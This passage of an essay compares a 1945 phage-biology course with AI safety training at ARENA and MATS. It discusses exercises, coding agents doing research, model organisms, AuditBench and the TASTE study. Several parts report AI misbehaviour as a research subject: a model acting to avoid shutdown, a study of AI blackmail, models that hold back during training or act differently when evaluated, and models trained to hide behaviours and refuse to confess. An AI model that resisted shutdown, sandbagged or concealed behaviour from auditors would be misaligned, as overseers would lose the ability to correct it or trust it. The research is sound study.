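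| Alignment science | 5 | Studying misaligned behaviour, reasoning and personas; building agents that investigate other models |

ARENA planned a run for October and November 2026 with an optional week of fundamentals, then a week each of interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, and a final week for a project. It expected about 30 participants. ARENA pairs participants for programming using an algorithm that draws on their daily feedback.

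Many exercises are guided replications of published research. According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, the writer starts with something concrete, such as a paper, replicates and understands it, and then turns it into exercises. One set covers linear probes. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A participant gives the model statements known to be true or false, records the activations, and looks for weights that make the weighted sum of the activations high for true statements and low for false ones. These weights define the probe, which the participant then tests on new statements. The new statements should differ in kind from the old ones, because a probe may succeed for an uninteresting reason, such as the true statements happening to mention better-known places.

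Like plaque assays, linear probes are simple to make, give a number for something invisible, and can be used on many different questions. But a plaque count estimates how many phages there are, and two competent people counting the same stock should agree. It is harder to say what a probe has measured. A participant can train a probe to detect whether statements are true, carry out every step correctly, and still end up with one that detects something else.

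Some of ARENA's newer exercises deal with this kind of problem. In one, participants work out why a steering experiment failed. Steering means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In another set, participants study a model that took steps to avoid being shut down before it had finished its tasks. They change features of the situation to find out whether the model is misaligned or has a more ordinary reason for its behaviour, such as misunderstanding its instructions.

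ARENA surveyed the 26 people who finished its May and June 2026 run. Their average rating of their own competence rose from 3.0 out of 10 before the course to 6.0 after it in reinforcement learning, and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations. Their confidence that they could build a small transformer from scratch rose from 6.6 to 9.2. No one tested these claims, and people who have just spent five weeks on something are likely to feel they have improved. Participants also estimated how long the four taught weeks would have taken them alone. Their answers add up to 9.6 weeks, which would make the course 2.4 times as fast as private study. One participant thought the speed mattered less than having the structure and motivation to study the material at all.

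In the same survey, some participants said they got through only about half of the interpretability material, and around ten criticised the lectures, usually because they felt rushed. The evaluations week gave participants less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. They thought they could have learned its contents alone in 1.3 weeks, the shortest estimate for any part of the course, yet some also wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, which they apparently found harder than writing the code.

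ARENA also has to revise its teaching far more often than Delbrück did. Biologists still count phages by their plaques, whereas ARENA warns that current AI safety techniques can become obsolete within months. Its second run included a unit on training at scale, which no longer has its own week. Even so, CAMBRIA, a three-week bootcamp scheduled for New York in July 2026, based its teaching on ARENA's curriculum, according to a listing in the *Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker*.

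Even so, most fellows do not learn these methods in a classroom. ARENA's three runs in 2026 had room for about 85 people in total. If all of them went on to MATS, they would fill less than a quarter of its roughly 360 annual places. Other fellows may have worked through the exercises at home, but a mentor cannot assume they have.

### Learning through a project

MATS and Anthropic fellows mostly learn whatever methods their own projects need. They also help choose the question and the data, and spend some weeks not knowing whether they chose well. Set exercises don't teach this, because the writer has already made those choices and confirmed that there is a result to find. A mentor can also explain why one result is worth following up and another is probably a mistake, which is difficult to put in a manual.

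The fellow also finishes with research to show an employer or others in the field. Anthropic's fellows produced their study of blackmail by AI models as a fellowship project, and a three-week course would have been too short for it.

But the methods a fellow learns depend heavily on the project, and the hundred or so mentors at MATS probably don't all teach the same ones. A fellow who spends twelve weeks training probes may never design an evaluation, and one who designs evaluations may never look at a model's activations, so neither can easily spot mistakes in the other's work.

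Project training also depends more on the individual mentor. A weekly hour with a mentor comes to 12 hours over a MATS programme. The phage students had 18 half-days of teaching, or 72 hours if each half-day lasted four. This comparison overstates the course's advantage, since a MATS mentor spends the hour on one fellow's own problem and may well give more than an hour. Still, a fellow whose mentor is busy or whose project goes badly has little other support, while a phage student who ruined an experiment could see at the next bench how it should have turned out.

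A fellowship could reduce both problems by starting with two weeks of common exercises. At MATS's winter rate of $1,600 a week, two weeks of stipends for 120 fellows would cost $384,000, and the fellows would have ten weeks left for their projects. That is a lot to spend if most of them already know the material. It would be more reasonable to test fellows on arrival, excuse those who can already build a probe and an evaluation, and ask some of those excused to help teach. The exercises would aim only to teach each fellow to repeat a simple experiment from any of the main areas and say what might be wrong with it.

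### What coding agents leave to teach

Much of what both ARENA and the fellowships teach is engineering, such as writing code, training models and managing computers. AI coding agents can now do a large part of this unaided. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked for the limits of the agents' abilities.

They took one research question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect that new data in a table no longer resemble the data a model expects. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with full web access, extra computing power and $3,000 to spend on the model. An author of each paper then reviewed the result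 as a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, with human help only on things like a bug in the agent software, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Beforehand, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving the first a score of 2 out of 6 and the second a 1.

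The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the human authors' own starting ideas, but gave them up too soon. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after 5. On the other question, the agent tried and rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, mostly with artificial data, and then wrote a paper arguing that the detector it had been looking for could not work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this inference "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

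The agents did receive criticism from AI reviewers, and the one built into their own system never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The reviews contained many of the objections that the human experts later raised, mixed in with minor ones. The agents gave them all similar weight and responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could list the faults in their work but didn't see which ones made the rest irrelevant.

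A second run of the data question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software, went wrong in similar ways. It did use real data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, most of it before testing any idea at a proper scale.

Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers to compare them with, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. AI companies have also released stronger models since the summer. For someone designing a course, the most important limitation is that the agents worked alone, whereas a fellow can tell an agent to go back and try the second idea properly. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what fellows need to contribute than of whether they will be needed.

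McDougall used to advise ARENA's students to do the exercises without an AI assistant, so that they would understand exactly what a model computes. He now leans towards letting more people use one to get through the material faster and complete by hand only the exercises that seem worth it. Participants in the May and June run most often asked ARENA to add material on working with coding agents, along with red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail), methods for overseeing AI systems more capable than their overseers, and more on AI control.

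Relying too much on agents is risky because a fellow who has only ever asked an agent for a probe may not know which of its choices to question. Margaretten could discover that the thickness of the jelly mattered because she was preparing the dishes and could compare them. A course should probably still have everyone build a small transformer, a probe and an evaluation by hand once. After that, it is hard to justify having participants spend a week on code that an agent can write in an afternoon.

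The time saved could go to half-days spent on results, which made up half of Delbrück's timetable and have no regular equivalent in ARENA. With agents doing the engineering, a class of fifteen pairs could run the same experiment in a morning, each with its own choice of data, and meet the next day to explain why their answers differed. Before starting, each pair could write down what result would make them abandon the idea and how much data they would need to see it. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment were weak at these decisions. A newcomer can practise them many times in three weeks, but may face them only once or twice in a fellowship, where one project takes the whole programme.

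Fellowships could also run the same experiment themselves. When a fellow has finished a project but not yet published it, the programme could give the research question to an agent and ask the fellow to review the agent's work. Ten such trials at the same model budget would cost $30,000 plus computing. Each fellow would practise judging research on a question they know well, and the programme would learn every few months which parts of the work it still needed to teach.

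## Working without one agreed experimental system

Students on the phage course practised their methods on one bacterium, strain B of *E. coli*, and mostly on the seven T phages that Delbrück had persuaded other researchers to adopt in 1944. If one pair measured a yield of 20 phages per bacterium and the pair beside them measured 200, someone had probably made a mistake, and published figures could help show which pair. Students could also keep using the same strains in their own laboratories. Alignment fellows have no equivalent shared system, because some study language models while others write proofs or analyse legislation.

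### What the T phages made possible

One project that followed the 1945 course shows how a shared system helped even when an experiment failed. Earlier one-step growth experiments had shown that T2, T4 and T6 burst bacteria after 21 to 25 minutes, but dense cultures stayed cloudy for hours. Doermann spent most of the summer trying to find out why. Delbrück's preliminary experiments had suggested that antisera against T1, T2 and T7 counteracted the delay. According to the Long Island Biological Association, Doermann tried antisera against all seven phages and could not repeat the result. He had not found the cause of the delay by the end of the summer, but because he was using the same phages and bacteria as Delbrück, his failure to repeat the result gave the others good reason to doubt it.

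A fixed set also let researchers look for exceptions systematically. Hershey had discovered that T2 and a mutant of T2 could multiply in the same bacterium, an exception to the rule that one phage excludes the other. Delbrück confirmed this and found that T4 and its mutant could too. He then turned to the 21 possible pairs of the seven T phages, but had no suitable bacteria for five of the pairs. Of the remaining 16, 14 showed complete or nearly complete exclusion. One of the two exceptions was T4 with T6, which are related. About 3% of the bacteria infected with both released both.

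The T phages were useful for judging equipment too. Martha Baylor and two colleagues tested a desk-sized electron microscope that the Radio Corporation of America had lent the laboratory. They already had pictures of the same phages from a larger model, so they could tell that the microscope was causing the poor images. At most 5% of their pictures were usable, and they advised against using the microscope for phage research.

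### Margaretten's difficult phage

Phyllis Margaretten tried to work outside the T set. She chose a new phage from a faecal sample, provisionally named it TPM, and planned to find out whether it was related to the T phages and which resistant strains of bacteria could withstand it. She also hoped to photograph it with an electron microscope. She first needed reliable counts and a strong stock, and spent much of her effort trying to get them.

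Margaretten's counts depended on the broth and salt in the dishes, and she had even more trouble making stocks. Unlike the T phages, TPM never cleared an ordinary broth culture at any salt concentration, so the usual method failed. She instead washed phages off dishes covered with plaques, which gave her about 100 million per millilitre.

She then found that magnesium chloride made the cultures clear, but clearing was a poor guide to the number of phages. Her best stocks came from cultures with 0.1% magnesium chloride, which cleared only moderately. Cultures with 1% cleared completely but contained far fewer phages. By the end of the summer she had only one tentative answer to her original questions, from tests with antisera which suggested that TPM was not closely related to the T phages.

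Margaretten suggested in her report that the standard phages might be easy to handle because researchers had selected them for it. People usually found new phages by passing filtered samples through successive liquid cultures until one cleared. A phage like TPM would fail at that stage and never enter anyone's collection. She had started from a plaque instead, and thought researchers would probably need both methods to find the full variety of phages.

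Neither Doermann nor Margaretten answered their main question that summer, but his negative results were relevant to a problem that several other people were studying, while hers were mostly useful for learning how to grow TPM. A newcomer with only a few weeks will usually learn more from a system that others have already made reliable. But nobody knows how far the results apply to the organisms that researchers set aside.

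### The range of work in one cohort

The 87 fellows in MATS's winter 2026 cohort presented 54 posters at the end of the programme. *MATS 9.0 Symposium* (MATS, 2026) sorts the posters into six categories.

| Category | Posters | Example of a subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 17 | How language models represent different personas internally |
| Oversight and control | 13 | Whether models can detect that someone is monitoring them |
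| Governance and strategy | 8 | What different groups of Americans fear about AI |
| Agency | 6 | Theoretical agents that distrust their own past or future selves |
| Evaluations | 6 | Tempting models to misbehave in realistic software projects |
| Security | 4 | An AI agent that entered more than 30 hacking competitions |

The projects vary because each stream has its own research agenda, and mentors usually propose the projects or help define them. According to MATS, mentors in one summer 2026 stream wanted people with both philosophical and mathematical skill to study when humans can justifiably trust an AI system, while another stream was building tests of defensive cybersecurity. That autumn MATS ran its first biosecurity track, whose subjects, it says, include detecting dangerous pathogens in genetic samples.

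A shared experimental system would not help with a survey of public opinion or a theorem about agents. Its absence matters more for the 36 posters on interpretability, oversight and evaluations, which mostly concern what language models do and why.

Many fellows who run experiments also build the models they experiment on. Alignment researchers use "model organism", a term borrowed from biology, for an AI model they have deliberately trained to behave in some unusual or harmful way. Because they know which behavior they trained into the model, they can test whether a method finds it. *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (MATS, 2025) lists at least five projects from the summer 2025 cohort that involved model organisms. One team's models held back during training to avoid learning certain things, and another's behaved differently when evaluated. Methods that work on different model organisms may not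 have been tested on the same problem.

### Comparing two fellows' projects

Bartosz Cywiński, a fellow in the summer 2025 cohort, trained three models to withhold information they had learned. He then tried to extract it with black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box methods, which examine or change its internal workings. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) also compared black-box and white-box methods for finding what a model conceals in *AuditBench*. Both lead authors were Anthropic fellows, and Cywiński's mentor, Arthur Conmy, was among their co-authors.

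Sheshadri and colleagues started from one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into the model in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess, which made 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

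An AI agent then investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most trials it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool, or 896 per tool. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many fragments of text for the model under investigation to continue. A white-box tool meant to make models more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%, partly because the models reported faults they did not have, which misled the agent.

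These percentages are comparable because the agent, the models and the rules were the same each time. Anyone can download the models and try another tool on them. Cywiński's results can't be compared directly with these because he used different models and secrets, and his tests did not include an agent that had to decide how to use each method. The absence of an agent could change the ranking by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which reveal useful evidence in a fixed test often fail to help an agent. In two-thirds of the trials that offered a simple text-completion tool, the agent never used it.

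Even within AuditBench, how much the white-box tools helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. The table shows how much the agent's success rate changed on average, in percentage points, when the agent had one of five white-box tools as well as chat.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples of answers that reveal nothing | +6.7 |
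| Demonstrations | Examples of answers that reveal nothing | Less than 1 either way |
| Documents | The same, plus confessions marked as bad | −3.5 |
| Demonstrations | The same, plus confessions marked as bad | −3.8 |

Two fellows studying the same 14 behaviours in different kinds of model could have reached opposite conclusions, each correct for the models they studied. A fellow who had trained only the first kind would have reported that looking inside a model helps to find hidden behaviours, and one studying the last kind would have reported the opposite.

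Other researchers have found the same problem elsewhere. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski and colleagues gave a small language model three harmless quirks, using up to seven training methods for each. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 19 of the resulting models in *How to train your model organism* (2026). Two of the models each showed a cake-baking quirk about 71% of the time, but in ordinary conversation one replied normally and the other kept repeating itself. The logit lens, a tool that translates the intermediate stages of a model's computation into words, revealed words related to the quirk more often in the model that replied normally.

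Across the 19 models, the logit lens tended to work better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. The correlation was strong (0.76), but the sample is small and the result does not prove that the damage caused the tool to fail. Training can also make a tool look more effective than it is. Some of the models that learned the cake quirk from documents carried traces of it in their activations even when processing unrelated text.

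Wang and colleagues therefore want researchers to check more than whether the unusual behaviour appears. They also compare an altered model with the original on general knowledge, conversation quality, and how natural its reasoning and activations look. All 11 earlier projects they reviewed had measured the target behaviour, but only four had fully reported a test of knowledge. The target behaviour is the only one of these measures that Wang and colleagues credit to both Cywiński's models and AuditBench. This slightly understates the work of Sheshadri and colleagues, who checked whether training had damaged their models' ability to follow instructions.

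Wang and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, which is to move the altered model some of the way back towards the original:

new weight = (1 − q) × original weight + q × altered weight

If training has changed a weight from 0.50 to 0.60 and q is 0.7, the new weight is 0.57. A q of 1 keeps the whole change, and a q of 0 removes it. The researcher looks for a value that preserves the behaviour while undoing most of the damage.

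### Whether to choose a shared system now

If every team's model organisms differ in ways that affect the results, one appealing solution is for the whole field to agree on a few, as the phage researchers did. Alignment researchers disagree about whether their field is ready for anything like that.

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, has drawn on Kuhn to argue that researchers come to agree on an approach after it succeeds. In Kuhn's account, an approach becomes a paradigm by solving a few problems that researchers using rival approaches also consider acute. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had advised people in a field without a paradigm to put a lot of effort into explaining their ways of thinking to one another. Kwa thought they should instead find out which problems the other camps care about and solve those with their own methods. He named five researchers as examples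 of the camps they should try to impress. One was David Bau, who co-wrote *How to train your model organism*.

Kwa was writing about paradigms in general, but his argument also suggests judging an experimental system by whether anyone has used it to solve a problem that matters to people who work on something else. The phage group had met that test before it had a treaty. In 1943, Luria and Delbrück published their evidence that bacteria mutate, and even geneticists with no interest in phages cared about the result. On this view, a committee that picked a standard language model for alignment research would achieve little until someone learned something important from the model.

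Other researchers worry more that the field will settle on the wrong approach. A field that adopts an approach early can also adopt its hidden assumptions and neglect whatever does not fit them. Many alignment researchers are most concerned about future systems more capable than people, and they disagree about how much experiments on weaker models reveal about those systems. A method could impress every camp when tested on today's models and still fail on the more capable ones. Newcomers may also learn to produce whatever prominent researchers already admire, become prominent themselves, and teach the next group to do the same.

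Kwa's test addresses the social risk reasonably well because it requires researchers to impress people who don't share their assumptions, which is harder than impressing people who do. His argument is less convincing about future systems, because rival camps can all be wrong about something that none of them can yet test. But waiting doesn't remove that uncertainty. Researchers who choose not to share a system now still have to experiment on something, and they will have more trouble noticing when their results disagree.

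AuditBench gives both sides some support. Adopting its easiest models as the standard would have been a mistake, because the white-box tools that helped on those models made results worse on others. But Sheshadri and colleagues could see this only because they varied the training while keeping the starting model, the behaviours and the investigating agent the same. The best choice for now is probably a shared set of models that differ in known ways, with room to add awkward ones. The phage group's set of seven phages, some of them related, had some of this variety, and Delbrück learned about exclusion by comparing pairs. The shared set of models should also include different starting models. The main AuditBench results all rest on Llama, although Sheshadri and colleagues have released versions based on a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B.

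### A course for a field with many systems

Cold Spring Harbor has taught a summer course in synthetic biology, the engineering of genes and cells to do new things, since 2013. *Ten Years of the Synthetic Biology Summer Course* (Haynes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) reports that the course's founders had to plan it without the settled techniques that older courses on subjects such as yeast genetics could rely on. They also had many organisms to choose from, and over the years the course has used bacteria, yeast and human cells.

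The course lasts two weeks and takes 16 students. In the first week the instructors divide them into three sections, which rotate through four one-day practicals over four days, with three practicals running in parallel each day. The topics change as the field does, but every version of the course since the first has taught students how to assemble DNA. In the second week students choose a research project that an instructor has brought from home, work on it in a small group for three days, then join a new group for a second project. They present the results at the end.

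Much of the work uses a cell-free system, a mixture that makes proteins from DNA without any living cells. Students get results in hours instead of days, so they can correct a mistake and try again within the same project. Instructors have used the system to test gene-editing tools, detect chemicals and, in 2022, make infectious phages. Students on different projects can therefore use the same experimental method even when they study different organisms. They also leave with a manual of the year's protocols.

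One exercise, the Five Primer Challenge, gives everyone the same starting point and the same measure of success. Students receive a small ring of DNA that makes *E. coli* glow a moderately bright green. They may design up to five short pieces of DNA, each 60 letters long, and have three or four days to produce the brightest bacteria they can. Their solutions have varied widely, but students can compare them by brightness.

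Haynes and colleagues, who were themselves instructors on the course, used LinkedIn and institutional websites to trace the careers of the 143 people who took it from 2013 to 2023. By 2024, 43 of them (30%) had taken new positions in industrial biotechnology, 17 had moved to postdoctoral posts and 16 had become faculty members. The instructors say they usually admit people whose scientific careers are already well under way, many of whom would have done well anyway. Work begun on the course also led to several publications, including the first report of gene-editing tools tested in the cell-free system. These are better evidence than the career data because they show that students and instructors could do original work in a two-week course without one shared organism. They do not show that the course gave synthetic biology common standards.

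A fellowship could copy this format fairly easily. In the first week, every pair of fellows could investigate the same AuditBench model with a fixed number of questions, then submit ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The organisers would know the right answer, which they rarely do in alignment research. The next day, the pairs could investigate a second model that had learned the same behaviour by a different method, to find out whether their approach still worked.

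After that, fellows could start separate projects. Anyone who developed a method for studying language models would also run it on two or three of the shared models and report those results alongside the main ones. This would add a few days to a twelve-week project and give fellows in the next cohort some numbers to compare with their own.

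## Setting a common standard of rigor

With shared models, fellows could compare numbers, but they would still have to agree on when to believe them. The organisers of the phage course began preparing students for this before they arrived. According to the 1945 notice, printed by the Long Island Biological Association, applicants should be able to multiply and divide large numbers easily, and know some calculus and the properties of exponential functions. The notice listed no biology, and the admission test covered the same mathematics.

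### How phage students checked their results

Students worked with large numbers whenever they diluted a stock. They needed exponential functions in the third laboratory period, when they measured how fast an antiserum inactivates phages. If the serum inactivates the same proportion of the remaining phages every minute, the fraction still active after t minutes is e^(−kt), where k is larger for a stronger serum. If 10% are still active after 5 minutes, k is ln(10) ÷ 5, or 0.46 per minute, and 1% should be active after 10 minutes. A student who finds 4% has probably either diluted incorrectly or used a mixture of phages, some of which the serum hardly affects.

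Students can use similar reasoning to settle a disagreement with their neighbours without asking the instructor who is right. The uncertainty in the difference between two plaque counts is about the square root of their sum. If one pair of students counts 150 plaques and another counts 180 from the same stock, the difference is 30 and its uncertainty is about 18, so chance could easily explain it. If the second pair had counted 250, the difference would be five times its uncertainty, and at least one pair would almost certainly have made a mistake.

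Half of the phage course was for students to evaluate and discuss their own experiments. According to the course notice, they were to plan no other work for the three weeks. The Long Island Biological Association reported that in 1946, when students worked in pairs and taught each other, Delbrück was able to add several more advanced experiments.

Joseph Reynolds, one of the assistants in 1945, applied the same habits to research. Demerec and Ugo Fano had concluded that a bacterium's mutation to resist one phage does not change its chance of mutating to resist another. Reynolds tested this more strictly by building a strain resistant to all seven T phages through five successive mutations. The mutants appeared about as often as in the original strain, except at the step involving T2, and he reported the exception. He also had to consider contamination, because a stray bacterium of another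 kind might resist all seven phages too. His final strain was still sensitive to mutants of T3 and T7, and he pointed out that such leftover sensitivity helps to tell a real mutant from a contaminant.

Delbrück was the only instructor in the first two years, and his assistants came from his own university. Adams, who joined him in 1947, had been his student the year before. Everyone who took the course therefore learned what counted as a good experiment from Delbrück or from someone he had taught. Colleagues remembered Delbrück as a blunt critic who might tell a seminar speaker that he did not believe a word of the talk.

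### Who judges a fellow's work

MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. If the mentors divided the fellows as evenly as possible, 80 would have one fellow and 20 would have two, so only 20 of the 7,140 possible pairs of fellows would share a mentor. Some streams have more than two fellows, but two fellows at neighbouring desks will usually have different mentors.

Mentors also rate their fellows for MATS, but when only one mentor rates a fellow, MATS cannot easily tell a strong fellow from a generous mentor. The mentor's opinion can also affect the fellow's job search. In the 2025 alumni survey, 21 of the 123 respondents said that a reference from their mentor had helped them.

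Research managers, the MATS staff who help fellows plan and make progress on their projects, see more of the cohort than a mentor does. Thirteen respondents credited one-to-one support from the MATS team. But a research manager whose fellows work on interpretability, biosecurity and the theory of agents can't be an expert in all three, and will often have to rely on the mentors for technical judgements.

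At the end of the main phase, MATS fellows present posters of their work at a symposium. They need something to show, but the results can be preliminary. Anthropic reports that over 65% of its fellows have published work from their fellowship, and the rest presumably include some who have not finished yet. Publication does not require outside review, since Anthropic also publishes fellows' work on its own research blog.

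Conference reviewers provide a more independent check, though many alumni have not yet passed it. The rates MATS gives for nine cohorts imply that 68 of 106 surveyed alumni had published something since the programme and 35 had a paper at a leading conference. The shares among all alumni are probably lower, given who tended to answer the survey. However, 33 of the 106 came from the two most recent cohorts and had had little time to publish.

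MATS has tried a common test of research judgement, but only for admission. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes an exercise in which applicants for summer 2026 evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS scored the answers and sorted them into four levels, from below expectations to above them, with a separate label for people who had misused AI tools. Only about 394 of the roughly 600 empirical applicants who reached the mentors took the test, because each stream could decide whether to use it. Delbrück could mark his admission test by checking the arithmetic, but whoever marks a test of research judgement must first decide what good judgement is.

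### Whether researchers agree on good work

Prominent researchers disagree in public about which work has been worth doing. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, Braun (2026) wished that the typical AI safety researcher would choose more ambitious problems, and blamed job and funding incentives. He had meant to list ambitious projects that had not paid off, to thank the people who tried them, but he was uncomfortable choosing whose work to include without a more thorough analysis and gave up.

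Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, replied that he was glad people had pursued some ambitious work, such as the Alignment Research Center's. But he thought mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out in detail how models compute their answers, had probably been bad for the field overall because its researchers could have done something more useful. Interpretability was the largest category at the winter 2026 MATS symposium.

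Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tried to measure how common such disagreements are for research proposals, which an argument on a forum can't show. Hasan Baig was an Anthropic fellow, and the other two work at Anthropic. They mainly wanted to find out whether AI models can judge safety research, but they first needed human judgements to compare the models with.

They started from 93 proposals that full-time researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had pitched to Anthropic fellows. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals. The team added some questions of their own and removed the weaker ones, leaving 45. The model then wrote three new proposals for each question, 135 in total.

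Baig and colleagues then recruited ten researchers from MATS and from Constellation, an independent AI safety research centre. They had six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of them scored each set of three proposals from 1 to 5 and recorded their confidence. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements with their partners and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not joined their discussion.

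For the final test, they kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored after the discussion at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances, since one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal about 77% of the time.

### What 77% agreement means

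Two people who toss coins to choose between two proposals will agree half the time, so 77% is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a researcher recognises the preferred proposal in a fraction k of the pairs and guesses on the rest. Half the guesses will be right, so

agreement = k + (1 − k) ÷ 2, which gives k = 2 × agreement − 1.

For 77% agreement, k is 0.54, which means the researchers agreed as often as if they had recognised the preferred proposal in 54% of the pairs and tossed a coin for the rest. The table applies the same formula to the other results.

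| Judgements | Comparisons | Agreement | Share recognised (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 370 | 53% | 6% |
| All, after discussion | 353 | 49% | None |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 65 | 68% | 36% |
| Strong confidence and a gap of two points, after discussion | 19 | 83% | 66% |
| The final test | 85 | 77% | 54% |
| Best AI model on the final test | 92 | 60% | 20% |

The first four rows cover proposals that answered the same question. There, the researchers agreed clearly more often than chance only when one of them was very confident, which was true of 65 of the 353 comparisons after discussion. Only 19 comparisons also had a gap of two points. The final test has more pairs because it also includes proposals that answered different questions. Those pairs are harder to validate because often no second researcher had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues estimated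 agreement on them by using scores from two different researchers where necessary. On the 50 pairs where a second researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Discussion seems to have helped less than the headline comparison suggests. Baig and colleagues report a rise from 53% to 68%, but the first figure covers all judgements and the second only confident ones. Among confident judgements, the rise was from 59% to 68%, which could be chance with 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. Across all judgements, agreement with people outside the discussion did not improve.

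The 53% figure probably understates how far alignment researchers agree in general. One model wrote all the proposals, and Baig and colleagues had already filtered out the weaker ones, so many of the remaining choices may have been close. The researchers sometimes judged work outside their own areas, and they had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them. A mentor who has worked with a fellow for twelve weeks has far more to go on. Even so, the researchers were experienced, some were from MATS itself, and their first opinions on an ordinary pair of proposals hardly predicted one another's.

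Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement.

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
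| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

A programme could reduce the misreadings and gaps in knowledge, which together make up 26%, by teaching fellows to read more carefully and giving them a common reading list. Experiments could eventually settle some of the factual disagreements. But researchers who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether novelty matters more than tractability, and a course that taught one answer to that question would be teaching a preference.

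### AI models as judges

If an AI model judged research well, a fellowship could have it apply the same standard to every project. Baig and colleagues found that models were not ready for this in August 2026. The best, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time with the most reasoning effort and 48% with little. The other models' results were within the margin of error of chance. Reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points.

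Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although they and the human researchers had been instructed not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models improved by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs where the proposals answered different questions, reaching 69%.

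Being a capable agent was evidently not enough to make a model agree with these researchers. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little.

A low score does not prove that a model has poor judgement. The labels record what ten people preferred after a short look, and a model with better judgement would sometimes disagree with them. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which ones lead to good research. This uncertainty makes little practical difference to a fellowship yet, because fellows would have no good reason to accept a model's verdict if it changes when someone swaps the order of the proposals.

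The reaction to *TASTE* is an example of how the field reviews fellows' work. One reader on LessWrong pointed out that the human researchers had discussed their judgements while the models had not, and that without discussion the humans had done no better than chance. The reader therefore questioned the conclusion that models perform worse than human researchers. Someone who appeared to be one of the authors agreed on both points and suggested it would be fairer to say that models perform worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated the time per proposal at ten minutes and thought this was too short for either the people or the models to form a considered opinion.

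These criticisms are useful, and a conference reviewer might have made them several months later. But forum readers can't require a correction, and Anthropic's summary states the original conclusion without the suggested qualification. On the phage course, a student who drew too broad a conclusion had to defend it the next day in front of Delbrück and the rest of the class.

### One standard or many

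When a field has many judges, one leader's blind spot is less likely to spread to everyone. Phage workers neglected lysogeny, in which a phage lies dormant inside a bacterium, partly because Delbrück doubted that it happened. Suppose each mentor has a 90% chance of turning down a certain kind of good project. If 100 mentors decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse it is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. Real mentors are less independent, since many work for the same few companies and read the same papers. If they behave like ten independent judges, the chance rises to about 35%.

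The same calculation applies to bad projects. A bad idea that only one mentor in ten would accept will almost certainly find a supporter among 100 independent mentors. A field with many standards therefore loses fewer unusual good ideas but spends more time on unusual bad ones. That tradeoff is reasonable if people can recognise the bad ideas after seeing the results. Phage researchers often could, because anyone with the same strains could repeat the experiment. Alignment researchers find this harder, and an outsider who can't judge the work may rely on the reputation of the fellow's mentor or employer.

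The case for a common standard is stronger for evidence than for the choice of problem. Shlegeris and an interpretability mentor can disagree about whether a project was worth doing and still agree on whether it had a proper comparison, enough trials, and a conclusion no broader than the data. Delbrück influenced both which questions phage workers asked and how they counted plaques, but a fellowship could require the same basic checks of every experimental project and leave mentors free to choose the problems.

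A short list of checks would cover most experimental work, though fellows who write proofs or study legislation would need different ones. Each report could give the number of trials, the result of the simplest alternative method, and an outcome that would have counted against the main claim. A fellow whose work was sound could fill this in within an hour, and one who needed longer would learn what the work still lacked.

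### Signs of a missing standard

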